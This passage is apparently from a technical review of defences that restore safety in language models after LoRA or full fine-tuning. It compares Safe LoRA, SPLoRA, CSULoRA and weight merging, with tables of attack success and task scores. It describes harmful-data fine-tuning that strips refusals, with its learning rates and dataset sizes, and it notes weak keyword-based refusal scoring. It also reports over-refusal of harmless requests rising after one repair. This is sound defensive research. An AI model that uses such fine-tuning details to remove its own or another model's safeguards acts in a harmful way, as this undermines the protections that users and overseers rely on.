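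If most of V's directions are that weak, the "exact" projector would delete most of the update, which would fit the reported scores. This is a guess about what the program did.

In their own experiments, Ao and colleagues rank matrices by the distance between each update and its projection. If the projector were the identity, that distance would be zero for every matrix in Llama-2. The distances they found differed from matrix to matrix, so their program did not compute the identity either.

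Anyone using the exact version can check it by adding up the diagonal entries of Ĉ. For a true projector, the sum is the number of dimensions it keeps. A sum of 4096 for a 4096 by 4096 matrix means the projection changes nothing, and a sum far from a whole number points to numerical error.

*CSULoRA* avoids the difficulty by choosing a smaller subspace. It keeps only the strongest directions of V, enough to account for 95% of the sum of the squared strengths, and builds a true projector from them. In the worked example, the upper output alone accounts for 99.4%, so the projector is diag(1, 0). It would leave the upper row of ΔW at its full size and place the lower row outside the subspace. The method also builds a matching projector for the input side, to account for which inputs an update responds to. The 95% cut-off is a choice, but projecting onto a square V needs some such cut-off to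 be meaningful.

Hsu's stated rationale does not quite match either formula. Hsu describes V as a safety-related vector in the space of all possible weight matrices. Projecting an update ΔW onto that vector would give ⟨V, ΔW⟩V/‖V‖², which is always a multiple of V. Safe LoRA instead uses the columns of V to pick out directions in the layer's output.

### How Hsu tested it

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a further test on Gemma. Hsu attached LoRA adapters of rank 8 to the query and value matrices and fine-tuned on three kinds of data:

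- PureBad, the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues had used
- Alpaca, with about 50,000 harmless instructions
- 1,000 dialogues with summaries, usually mixed with the 100 harmful examples

Llama-2 was trained for five passes over the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but Llama-3 needed a much higher rate, 10⁻³, before the harmful examples removed its refusals. Hsu left Llama-3 out of the Alpaca test because at a sensible learning rate the attack success rate rose by only about three points.

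The safety test used Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions. The reported rates are consistent with using all 330 of them, in which case 3.03% would mean ten answers. Besides the GPT-4 harmfulness score, Hsu reports an attack success rate, which counts an answer as a successful attack if it contains no refusal phrase from a fixed list that includes "illegal", "As an" and "Hello!". An answer that explains how to commit a crime and adds that it is illegal would therefore count as a refusal, and a harmless answer with none of these phrases would count as a successful attack.

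For the dialogue task, utility is the average Rouge-1 F1 score over 200 test dialogues. This score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. For the other two datasets, utility is the MT-Bench score, which measures general conversation rather than any particular task.

The results against no defence were as follows. The last row is for full fine-tuning and the others are for LoRA.

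| Model | Fine-tuning data | Attack success: aligned → fine-tuned → repaired | Utility: aligned → fine-tuned → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 3.03% → 95.76% → 3.03% | 6.31 → 4.54 → 6.34 (MT-Bench) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 7.27% → 94.85% → 6.36% | 5.18 → 5.85 → 5.05 (MT-Bench) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 3.03% → 86.67% → 6.67% | 6.31 → 5.06 → 5.62 (MT-Bench) |
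| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dialogues and harmful examples | 3.03% → 45.45% → 8.79% | 34% → 50.66% → 49.79% (Rouge) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dialogues and harmful examples | 6.36% → 20.61% → 10.30% | 28.66% → 49.37% → 49.04% (Rouge) |
| Gemma | Dialogues and harmful examples | 2.12% → 93.33% → 32.42% | 32.38% → 49.95% → 46.49% (Rouge) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dialogues only | 3.03% → 9.70% → 3.94% | 34% → 49.57% → 50.96% (Rouge) |
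| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dialogues only | 6.36% → 7.27% → 6.97% | 28.66% → 49.04% → 47.64% (Rouge) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (full) | 100 harmful examples | 3.03% → 95.45% → 3.03% | 6.31 → 4.33 → 6.40 (MT-Bench) |

Each result is a single figure without error bars. Hsu reports an attack success rate of 7.27% for the aligned Llama-3 model in one experiment and 6.36% in another, a difference of three answers, so gaps of about one percentage point mean very little. Hsu also compared Safe LoRA with defences that add safety examples to the training data, and some of these had slightly lower attack success rates in individual tests.

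### Purely harmful data: back to the aligned model

Safe LoRA's most striking result is also its least informative, because the repaired model scored almost the same as the original aligned model. After Llama-2 was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, Safe LoRA reduced its attack success rate from 95.76% to 3.03%, the same as the aligned model's. Its harmfulness score was 1.055, against 1.058 for the aligned model, and its MT-Bench score was 6.34, against 6.31.

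In this experiment Hsu projected every adapted matrix, without using the threshold. Because C removes most of an update in a typical direction, projecting every matrix should leave a model very close to the aligned one, whatever the fine-tuning had taught it. The scores fit that explanation, especially for Llama-3. Harmful fine-tuning had raised its MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85, and the repair lowered it to 5.05 while undoing the damage.

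The same thing happened after full fine-tuning, where the MT-Bench score also rose from 4.33 to 6.40, close to the aligned model's 6.31.

Returning to the aligned model is the best outcome when the training data contains nothing worth learning. But the user could get the same result by deleting the adapter, so this test cannot show that Safe LoRA separates harmful changes from useful ones.

Hsu justifies projecting every update by comparing how far projection moves the updates from different fine-tuning data. The measure is 1/(1 + ‖CΔW − ΔW‖) for each matrix, combined over all matrices, so a lower value means that projection moves the updates further. For Llama-2, it was 0.80 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, 0.73 after the dialogues with harmful examples and 0.45 after purely harmful data. Hsu takes the low value as a sign that the model trained in an unsafe direction. However, if C shrinks an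 update almost to zero, ‖CΔW − ΔW‖ is roughly ‖ΔW‖, and the measure mostly reflects the update's size.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) later found similar evidence for harmless data in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on code, then German summaries, then science questions, which raised its attack success rate from 52.1% to about 76%. They applied the same C to 128 attention matrices. With τ at 1.0, which projects all of them, the rate fell to 50.4% (121 harmful answers out of 240, compared with 125 for the aligned model).

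Mistral's aligned and repaired models both answer half of the harmful requests in this test. Projecting the whole update restores the aligned model's behaviour, whether or not it was safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure whether Mistral could still do the three tasks afterwards.

### Alpaca: a large drop on a loose measure

Fine-tuning on Alpaca is closer to what an ordinary user might do, since the dataset contains no harmful examples. Llama-2's attack success rate rose to 86.67% after fine-tuning and fell to 6.67% after the repair. The repair also lowered the harmfulness score from 2.25 to 1.09.

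The attack success rate without the repair overstates the damage. The answers averaged 2.25 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, so at most 31% can have had the worst score. Most of the "successful attacks" must have been answers that lacked a refusal phrase but that GPT-4 did not consider extremely harmful. Qi and colleagues used a stricter count and found a rate of 16.1% for the same model. The repair clearly improved both of Hsu's measures, but part of the 80-point fall comes from counting every answer without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack.

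The effect on utility is harder to judge. The MT-Bench score rose from 5.06 to 5.62, but the aligned model had scored 6.31 before any fine-tuning. Training on Alpaca had lowered the score, so a repair that only removed part of that training would also raise it. In the separate comparison of the fast and exact projectors, Hsu gives an MT-Bench score of 6.35 for the fast version on Alpaca, and it is not clear why this differs from the 5.62 above.

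### Dialogue summaries: the most convincing test

The dialogue experiment is the best evidence for Safe LoRA because fine-tuning taught the model a real skill, which deleting the adapter would have removed. The aligned Llama-2 model scored only 34% on the summaries, and fine-tuning on the dialogues with harmful examples raised this to 50.66%. With τ at 0.35, Safe LoRA projected 7 of the 64 adapted matrices. The attack success rate fell from 45.45% to 8.79% and the summary score dropped to 49.79%, so the repaired model kept about 95% of its gain.

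This shows that a few matrices can account for much of the lost safety and very little of the new skill. But if C shrinks the seven updates heavily, deleting them might have worked just as well, so the result does not show that the projection matters.

Ao and colleagues tested almost exactly this, using their own distance measure to select the updates. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogues mixed with the same harmful examples, and the resulting model had an attack success rate of 25.32%. Replacing the ten most suspect updates with their projections reduced the rate to 6.73%, and deleting them reduced it to 6.92%. The summary scores were 31.12% with projection and 30.86% with deletion.

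Deletion gave a lower attack success rate than projection in six of the seven pairings of model and dataset, though most of the gaps were around one percentage point. These look like single runs, so they don't establish that deletion is better. But if the direction of the projected update mattered much, projection should have had the lower rates. The benefit more likely comes from choosing the right matrices and shrinking their updates.

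Safe LoRA did less well on the other two models. On Llama-3, where Hsu projected about three times the share of matrices, the attack success rate fell from 20.61% to 10.30% and the summary score hardly changed. Gemma's rate fell from 93.33% to 32.42%, so the repaired model still answered about a third of the harmful requests. Its harmfulness score was 2.2, and it lost 3.5 points on the summaries, a fifth of its gain from fine-tuning.

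Hsu also varied the share of harmful examples in the dialogue data for Llama-2:

| Harmful share | Matrices projected | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, repaired | Rouge, undefended | Rouge, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 18.18% | 12% | 46.19% | 49.67% |
| 30% | 18 | 66.67% | 8.79% | 50.19% | 48.92% |
| 50% | 34 | 80.91% | 10.30% | 48.24% | 49.71% |

The repair kept working as the data got worse, although Hsu projected more matrices each time. The 10% run also shows how unstable these measurements are. Its mixture is nearly the same as in the main experiment, where 100 of the 1,100 examples were harmful, yet its undefended rate was 18.18%, compared with 45.45% in the main experiment. That gap is bigger than many of the differences that papers in this field report between defences.

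Most users will have no harmful examples in their data, so the dialogue-only runs are the closest match for them. On Llama-2, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to 9.70% (32 of 330 prompts), and the repair lowered it to 3.94% (13 prompts) without reducing the summary score. On Llama-3, fine-tuning had barely affected safety. The repair changed the outcome for one prompt out of 330 and lowered the task score by 1.4 points.

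## Choosing how much of the update to correct

If projection corrects too few of the update's matrices, the model still answers harmful requests. Correcting too many removes what the model learned from fine-tuning and leaves it close to the original aligned model.

Hsu measured this trade-off on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning it on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples. Projecting more matrices generally lowered the summary score. The best balance came from projecting about 11% of them, which lowered the score by less than two points. Only a few of the 64 similarity scores were notably low, so it was clear where to stop for this model. Hsu reports that the harmfulness score fell by more than 2 at that point, but such a drop is impossible in the main experiment, where the score started at 2.63 and could not go below 1.

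### How Safe LoRA's settings moved

A user of Safe LoRA can either set the similarity threshold τ or fix the number of adapted matrices (often called "layers" in papers) to project, starting with the least similar. For Llama-2, Hsu projected more matrices as the share of harmful training examples rose, from 7 (with τ at 0.35) to 18, 34 and finally all 64 when every example was harmful. Llama-3 fine-tuned on the dialogue data needed about 35% of its matrices projected.

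Hsu does not explain where the counts of 18 and 34 came from. If τ stayed at 0.35 and more updates fell below it, the weights alone determined the counts, and any user could find them the same way. If Hsu picked the counts to suit the data, the repair relied on knowing how much of the data was harmful, which a defender may not know. A company that sells fine-tuning can't easily tell which customers have slipped in harmful examples, and a developer who trains on thousands of customer conversations has probably not read them all.

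Hsu projected all the matrices after purely harmful training because projection moved those updates further, but the measure of that movement mostly reflects the size of an update. For Llama-3, the measure fell from 0.67 after training on the dialogues to 0.46 after training on purely harmful examples, but Hsu used ten times the learning rate for the harmful examples, which would probably have enlarged the updates whatever the examples contained. Hsu also gives no value at which a user should switch from projecting a few matrices to projecting all of them.

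Hsu suggests that Llama-3 needed more projection because its alignment is weaker than Llama-2's. That is possible, but Llama-3 also needed a higher learning rate before harmful examples removed its refusals, which suggests that its alignment is stronger. The explanation is hard to test with only two models.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

A published threshold can have little effect on a new model. *CSULoRA* found that τ = 0.35 projected very few matrices and gave nearly the same result as plain LoRA. The paper therefore used 0.5, the default in Hsu's released code. That threshold worked well on Gemma-3-4B but did not lower the attack success rate of Llama-3.2-3B.

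Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried lower thresholds on the Mistral model they had fine-tuned on three tasks in turn. Projecting every matrix (τ = 1.0) had brought its attack success rate back to that of the aligned model, but the lower thresholds did little. The rate was 77.5% with τ at 0.1, 72.9% at 0.3 and 77.5% at 0.5, compared with about 76% without the repair. They tested no thresholds between 0.5 and 1.0, so a useful setting may lie there.

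On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, τ = 0.5 did lower the attack success rate, from 38.3% to 20.3% when averaged over three orderings of the same tasks. But it also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that look dangerous from 11.1% to 43.7%. The aligned model's rates were 5.8% for attack success and 72.4% for these mistaken refusals, so the repair took the model slightly more than halfway back on both measures. This is what one would expect if projection mainly undoes part of the fine-tuning.

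Projecting a fixed number of matrices didn't solve the problem. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado projected only the ten least similar of Llama-3's 128 adapted matrices, the attack success rate was still 36.5%. That is 8% of the matrices, close to the 11% that was enough in Hsu's Llama-2 experiment.

Thresholds may not transfer partly because the similarity score depends on how evenly alignment training spread its changes over a matrix's output directions. Suppose training changed a fraction f of those directions equally strongly and left the rest alone. An update that uses all the directions equally then has a similarity of √f. Safe LoRA would project this update only if f were below about 12% with τ at 0.35, or below 25% with τ at 0.5. The same update could therefore fall below the threshold in one model and well above it in another, even if it were equally harmful in both. Real alignment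 differences are less tidy than this, and nobody seems to have checked whether this effect explains the results above.

A user who adopts a published threshold should at least count how many matrices fall below it. If none or only one does, the repair has barely changed the model.

The loss in task performance is just as hard to predict. For each combination of model and dataset, Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained with several LoRA settings and numbers of passes over the data, applied Safe LoRA, and picked the most accurate repaired model and the safest one.

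For Llama-3.1-8B on the GSM8K maths problems, the model fine-tuned with plain LoRA had an accuracy of 68.5% and gave harmful answers to 6.9% of the safety prompts. The most accurate repaired model had an accuracy of 67.8% and a harmful answer rate of 3.2%. The safest one lowered the harmful answer rate to 2.5%, but its accuracy was 49.7%, compared with 45.9% for the aligned model before fine-tuning. Choosing the safest model would have lost most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, while reducing harmful answers by only another 0.7 percentage points.

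The Qwen models behaved differently. On GSM8K, the most accurate repaired Qwen-3-4B was more accurate than plain LoRA (79.1% against 72.8%) and gave fewer harmful answers (6.9% against 8.5%). After training on science questions, the safest repaired Qwen-3-8B was less accurate than plain LoRA (67.8% against 77.7%) and gave more harmful answers (6.6% against 5.7%). The models in each comparison can also differ in their LoRA settings, so the repair may not account for the whole gap.

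### SPLoRA: delete the most suspect updates

Ao and colleagues replace both the similarity score and the projection. Their method, SPLoRA, finds the matrices whose updates lie furthest from their projections and deletes those updates, which returns the matrices to their aligned weights.

For each adapted matrix i, the program first computes the distance

dᵢ = ‖ΔWᵢ − PᵢΔWᵢ‖,

where Pᵢ is the projector built from V. It then converts the distance into a score called E-DIEM (Empirical Dimension-Insensitive Euclidean Metric):

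E-DIEMᵢ = (s_max − s_min) / IQR × (dᵢ − d̄).

Here d̄ is the mean distance over the adapted matrices, and IQR is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of those distances. The terms s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest possible distances. The program keeps an update if its score is below a threshold t and deletes it otherwise. Ao and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold is too sensitive to the task and the checkpoint, so they set t to the tenth-highest score. SPLoRA therefore always deletes ten updates, out of a total of 128 for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

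The extra terms in E-DIEM adapt an older measure, DIEM, to the weights of language models. Distances between large matrices tend to grow with the number of entries, and DIEM corrects for this by subtracting a theoretical expected distance. E-DIEM subtracts the observed mean instead. But if all the matrices in a model share the same mean, IQR and range, as the definitions suggest, the extra terms cannot change the order of the scores, so deleting the ten matrices with the highest E-DIEM is the same as deleting the ten with the largest plain distance dᵢ.

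That distance grows with the size of the update, whereas Safe LoRA's cosine similarity ignores size. An update of norm 10 with a tenth of its squared norm outside the subspace has a distance of √10, or about 3.2. An update of norm 2 that lies entirely outside has a distance of only 2, so SPLoRA would delete the first update before the second. In practice, E-DIEM selected matrices throughout Llama-2, while cosine similarity selected mostly those near the beginning and end.

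The table below shows the main results. "Harmful" in the second column means that Ao and colleagues added the 100 harmful examples from Hsu's experiments to 1,000 ordinary ones.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Attack success, no repair | Attack success, Safe LoRA | Attack success, SPLoRA | Rouge-1, no repair | Rouge-1, SPLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dialogues and harmful | 25.32% | 8.57% | 6.92% | 31.04% | 30.86% |
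| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Dialogues and harmful | 22.52% | 9.37% | 5.73% | 30.94% | 31.12% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dialogues and harmful | 23.52% | 9.40% | 8.85% | 35.35% | 37.82% |
| Gemma-7B-it | Dialogues and harmful | 70.46% | 33.56% | 25.64% | 32.61% | 34.32% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca and harmful | 80.81% | 9.65% | 7.18% | 24.32% | 25.32% |
| Gemma-7B-it | Alpaca and harmful | 85.32% | 16.42% | 14.31% | 27.57% | 27.92% |
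| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca only | 25.23% | 7.43% | 4.61% | 24.57% | 25.03% |

SPLoRA had a lower attack success rate than Safe LoRA in every row of the table and barely reduced task performance. But a quarter of the attacks still succeeded on the Gemma model fine-tuned on dialogues.

Better selection seems to account for part of the advantage. The version that projects the selected updates instead of deleting them also beat Safe LoRA in all seven rows, by between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points. Ao and colleagues did not compare E-DIEM with choosing the largest updates or ten at random, so the results don't show how much the alignment difference contributes to the selection.

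Some of the reported numbers are also hard to explain. The Llama-2 model without fine-tuning has an attack success rate of 5.22% in the dialogue experiment and 15.45% in the Alpaca one, although the fine-tuning data cannot affect it. For Alpaca alone, the harmfulness score after SPLoRA is 0.79, which is below the scale's minimum of 1.

Ao and colleagues chose to delete ten updates after trying four settings on Llama-2 with dialogues and harmful examples:

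| Updates deleted | Attack success rate | Rouge-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.93% | 29.76% |
| 10 | 6.92% | 30.86% |
| 15 | 7.56% | 28.83% |
| 20 | 8.62% | 28.48% |

The attack success rate rises when more than ten updates are deleted, although it should keep falling toward the aligned model's 5.22% if deletion moves the model steadily back toward that one. The differences are small and may be noise. If so, deleting any number of updates from five to twenty would be about equally good for safety on this model. The sweep also used tests on harmful prompts to choose the setting.

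SPLoRA cut the time to generate an answer by about 12%, from 0.75 to 0.66 seconds for Llama-2. This speedup should matter only to users who do not merge the adapter into the model. Removing ten of 128 small adapters seems unlikely to save that much time on its own, so shorter answers may also have contributed.

### CSULoRA: shrink in proportion

Safe LoRA and SPLoRA correct some matrices and leave the rest unchanged. CSULoRA corrects every matrix, but by different amounts, so the user doesn't have to choose which ones to correct.

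The method starts from its two projectors onto the strongest directions of V, P_L for the output side and P_R for the input side, both with the 95% cut-off. Multiplying the update by these projectors and their complements splits it into four blocks:

- P_L ΔW P_R, inside the alignment subspace on both sides
- P_L ΔW (I − P_R), inside on the output side only
- (I − P_L) ΔW P_R, inside on the input side only
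- (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R), outside on both sides

The four blocks add up to the original update and are perpendicular to one another, so their energies (squared Frobenius norms) add up to the energy of the update.

CSULoRA then looks for a new update X that stays close to the old one while having less energy in the last three blocks. It minimises

½‖X − ΔW‖² + ½ Σ λ_b‖X_b‖²,

where the sum runs over those three blocks and λ_b is the penalty on block b. Because the blocks are perpendicular, the program can solve for each one separately. Setting the derivative for block b to zero gives X_b − ΔW_b + λ_b X_b = 0, so

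X_b = γ_b ΔW_b, with γ_b = 1/(1 + λ_b).

The first block has no penalty and stays as it is. Each of the others shrinks by its own factor γ_b, without any training or search.

The penalties come from the update itself. For a block with energy E_b,

λ_b = E_b/E_ref, where E_ref is the energy of the first block plus β times the energy of all four.

The paper sets β to 0.05. A block with much less energy than the first block barely changes, while a block that accounts for most of the update shrinks a lot.

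Suppose the four blocks have energies of 2, 1, 1 and 6. The total is 10, so E_ref = 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5. The penalties and factors are then:

| Block | Energy before | λ | γ | Energy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside on both sides | 2 | none | 1 | 2 |
| Inside on the output side only | 1 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Inside on the input side only | 1 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Outside on both sides | 6 | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

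The repair reduces the total energy from 10 to 3.54, so the update keeps about 59% of its norm. The share of the energy in the block outside on both sides falls from 60% to about 15%. The formula implies that no penalised block can keep more energy than a quarter of E_ref (0.625 here), however much it had at the start.

The constant β keeps the denominator of λ from reaching zero, which limits how far a block can shrink. If the whole update lay outside on both sides, λ would be 1/0.05 = 20 and the block would keep 1/21 of its size, or just under 5%.

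Doubling the whole update multiplies every energy by four and leaves the factors unchanged. So the factors depend only on how the update divides among the blocks, whereas SPLoRA's distance also depends on the update's size.

The corrected update may no longer fit the original adapter, because scaling the blocks differently can raise its rank from r to as much as 2r. CSULoRA computes the singular value decomposition of the corrected update, keeps the r strongest components and splits them into new matrices B and A. The result is the closest rank-r update to the corrected one, but it is not exactly the solution of the minimisation problem. The paper describes the first block as preserved exactly, which is true only before this reduction in rank. A user who plans to merge the adapter into the model can skip the reduction and add the full corrected update to the weights.

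CSULoRA needs no harmful prompts to choose a threshold, so it is the closest of the three methods to being data-free. It still has two settings, the 95% cut-off and β, and the paper reports results for only one value of each. Attack success rates were slightly below the aligned model's on both models tested. The training data in each case included 5% unsafe examples, so it is still unknown how much task performance a user with harmless data would lose by applying CSULoRA.

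### What the rules assume about the rest of the update

Safe LoRA treats the part of an update outside the alignment subspace as harmful in matrices with a low similarity score and as harmless everywhere else. This makes sense if most of the damage is in a few matrices, as it seemed to be in Hsu's Llama-2 experiment. It fails if the damage is spread thinly across many matrices, because each one's score might then stay above the threshold.

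SPLoRA deletes a whole update, including the part inside the subspace, if the part outside is large enough. This preserves task performance only if the task can do without all ten deleted updates. Dialogue summarization apparently could, but a task that depended on one of them would suffer more from deletion than from a partial correction.

CSULoRA's rule allows for a mixture of useful and harmful changes outside the subspace, and shrinks a block of these changes more when it is larger relative to the part of the update inside the subspace. But a new skill may also need large changes in directions that alignment training hardly used. Block energies can't distinguish these changes from harmful ones, so CSULoRA would shrink both equally.

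Like Safe LoRA, SPLoRA and CSULoRA fail to correct an update that exactly reverses alignment training. If ΔW = −V, at least 95% of the update's energy falls in CSULoRA's first block, which the method does not shrink. The rest falls in the block outside on both sides, which keeps about 95% of its size. The repaired matrix would be almost identical to the base model's, and only a test on harmful requests would reveal that the repair had failed.

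## Merging the fine-tuned model with the aligned one

Linear merging is the simplest repair that edits a model's weights. For every weight, a program takes a weighted average of the aligned and fine-tuned values:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_fine-tuned.

At λ = 0 the result is the aligned model, and at λ = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. Since the fine-tuned weights are the aligned weights plus the update, the formula for one matrix W₀ simplifies to

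(1 − λ)W₀ + λ(W₀ + ΔW) = W₀ + λΔW.

Merging only multiplies the fine-tuning update by λ, and it needs no base model. A LoRA user can do this by changing the adapter's scaling factor, without averaging two checkpoints, because the merged weights are W₀ + λBA. For example, Farn and colleagues trained adapters of rank 8 with a scaling setting of 16, which adds (16/8)BA to each matrix. Changing the 16 to 8 gives a merge with λ = 0.5. Halving both B and A would be a mistake because it would leave only a quarter of the update.

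Unlike the projection methods, merging also shrinks an update that reverses alignment training. If ΔW = −V, a merge with λ = 0.5 gives a model halfway between the base and aligned models, which is still less safe than the aligned model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested such mixtures for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The mixtures' safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text generation, fell as the share of base weights grew, and levelled off near the base model's score.

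Farn and colleagues use θ_base for the weights of the aligned model, not the pretrained one. Merging the fine-tuned model with the pretrained model by mistake would make it less safe.

### An idea from computer vision

The method closely resembles WiSE-FT, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues developed for image classifiers in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). They worked mainly with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that can classify many kinds of picture. Fine-tuning CLIP on the ImageNet photo collection made it better at classifying ImageNet photos but often worse at classifying sketches and other unusual images. WiSE-FT averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. This raised accuracy on five test sets of unusual images by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points.

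Averaging two unrelated networks typically gives a network no better than a random one. But Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between a model's weights and those of its fine-tuned version, probably because the two models share part of their training. They recommend averaging the two models equally when the user knows nothing else about the task.

*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) found an exception. After its own fine-tuning method, merging with equal weights no longer gave near-best results, perhaps because the model's parameters had moved too far from their starting values. The same could happen to a language model after long training at a high learning rate, so a user should test the merged model rather than assume it falls between the two originals.

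### Tests on language models

Farn and colleagues (Findings of EMNLP 2025) tested the average on refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four harmless tasks, three times each. They tried λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and kept the value that scored best on the task's validation data. They used WildGuard, a safety classifier, to assess the models' answers to harmful requests from AdvBench and HEx-PHI.

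The table shows the HEx-PHI results for the two larger models. The reasoning and code scores are the share of problems solved (within ten tries for code). The medical and tool-use scores measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, on a scale up to 1.

| Model | Task | Task score: aligned → fine-tuned → merged | Attack success: aligned → fine-tuned → merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Reasoning | 61.3% → 67.8% → 69.2% | 1.2% → 12.4% → 6.4% |
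| Llama-3-8B | Medical advice | 0.524 → 0.571 → 0.574 | 1.2% → 38.9% → 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Code | 71.6% → 74.2% → 75.3% | 1.2% → 11.7% → 4.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tool use | 0.898 → 0.899 → 0.927 | 1.2% → 3.5% → 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 24.2% → 65.9% → 67.0% | 9.1% → 17.9% → 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medical advice | 0.527 → 0.575 → 0.572 | 9.1% → 12.4% → 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 85.9% → 88.1% → 89.4% | 9.1% → 8.0% → 7.9% |
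| Qwen2.5-7B | Tool use | 0.936 → 0.937 → 0.949 | 9.1% → 8.1% → 9.4% |

Gemma stayed safe throughout, with a HEx-PHI rate of at most 5.8% after fine-tuning. Across all three models, merging lowered the HEx-PHI rate in ten of the twelve model-task pairs. It raised the task score in nine of the twelve, and the other three scores fell by 0.003 or less. Merging also restored most of Llama's ability to follow detailed instructions, which fine-tuning had reduced.

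In the medical result for Llama, merging undid about 92% of the rise in attack success but kept the whole task gain. If both had changed in proportion to λ, merging would have undone 92% of the task gain too. A single scaling factor must have worked because the task needed only part of the update, while most of the harmful answers appeared only as the update approached its full size.

That pattern may depend on the tasks, which were fairly light. Most models had trained for only 500 steps of eight examples each. Qwen's jump from 24% to 66% on reasoning looks too large to be new reasoning ability. The model more likely learned the answer format that the test expects, and a small part of an update may be enough for that.

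Farn and colleagues also compared merging with dropout and weight decay, neither of which reliably protected refusals. On the reasoning task, Llama's HEx-PHI rate was 30.7% with weight decay, against 12.4% with plain fine-tuning. This gap is odd because, at their learning rate, weight decay would have shrunk the update by no more than about 5% in 500 steps. The runs may have differed in length. That would not affect the comparison between merged and unmerged models, which come from the same training run.

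All the safety tests used fixed lists of plainly worded harmful requests. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) criticizes several merging papers for this, including this one and the SafeMERGE paper. A merged model that refuses a direct request might still answer it if an attacker rewords it.

### Task data alone can pick an unsafe λ

Besides the plain average, Farn and colleagues tried two more elaborate merging methods. SLERP moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. DARE drops a random part of the update and enlarges the rest to compensate. The three methods gave similar results on most tasks, but for Llama fine-tuned on the medical task, the HEx-PHI rate was 4.1% with the plain average, 23.4% with DARE and 24.3% with SLERP.

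Such a gap is hard to explain from the formulas. A LoRA update is usually small compared with the weights it changes, so the arc and the straight line almost coincide, and DARE gives λΔW on average. The most likely cause is that tuning on the validation data gave linear merging a smaller λ than the other two methods.

The SLERP model had the best medical score of the three, 0.579 against 0.574 for linear merging, but it answered about six times as many harmful requests. Without safety data, a more cautious rule is to find the best task score over all values of λ, decide how large a drop from that score is acceptable, and take the smallest λ that stays within that limit.

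### SafeMERGE: merging only the suspect layers

A single λ shrinks every layer's update equally, including layers where fine-tuning did no harm. SafeMERGE merges only the layers that fail Safe LoRA's similarity test. Each update below the threshold τ becomes

λΔW + (1 − λ)ΔW_safe,

where ΔW_safe is the matching update from the safety-tuned reference model.

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four models on GSM8K and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They found the best balance with τ around 0.7 and λ between 0.6 and 0.9. At these settings, they merged 28 of the 64 adapted matrices in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models, though merging as few as eight cut harmful answers substantially. Because they had tuned these settings on the test prompts, they repeated the search for Llama-3.1 on GSM8K with a fifth of the data. They got the same threshold,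 and the results on the rest of the data were consistent.

The harmful answer rates below are for DirectHarm. "Whole merge" is their version of merging every layer with the aligned model.

| Model and task | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | Whole merge | SafeMERGE | Task accuracy: aligned → SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 9.5% | 7.5% | 22.7% → 27.0% |
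| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 5.0% | 12.5% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 55.2% → 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 13.5% | 8.8% | 73.8% → 78.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | 11.3% | 23.5% | 16.7% | 14.2% | 9.1% | 74.4% → 79.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% | 58.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B, PubMedQA | 18.2% | 26.0% | 19.5% | 17.6% | 8.5% | 73.6% → 80.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 14.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 17.7% | 10.1% | 54.6% → 78.4% |
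| Qwen-2.5-7B, PubMedQA | 14.2% | 20.2% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 11.1% | 73.2% → 79.5% |

SafeMERGE had the lowest rate of the three repairs in every row except Llama-2 on PubMedQA, where it tied with the whole merge. The models lost little accuracy. On GSM8K, the repair lowered Llama-2's score from 27.4% to 27.0% and raised Qwen-2's from 70.1% to 72.9%. Safe LoRA kept Qwen-2 slightly more accurate, at 74.4% on GSM8K and 82.8% on PubMedQA.

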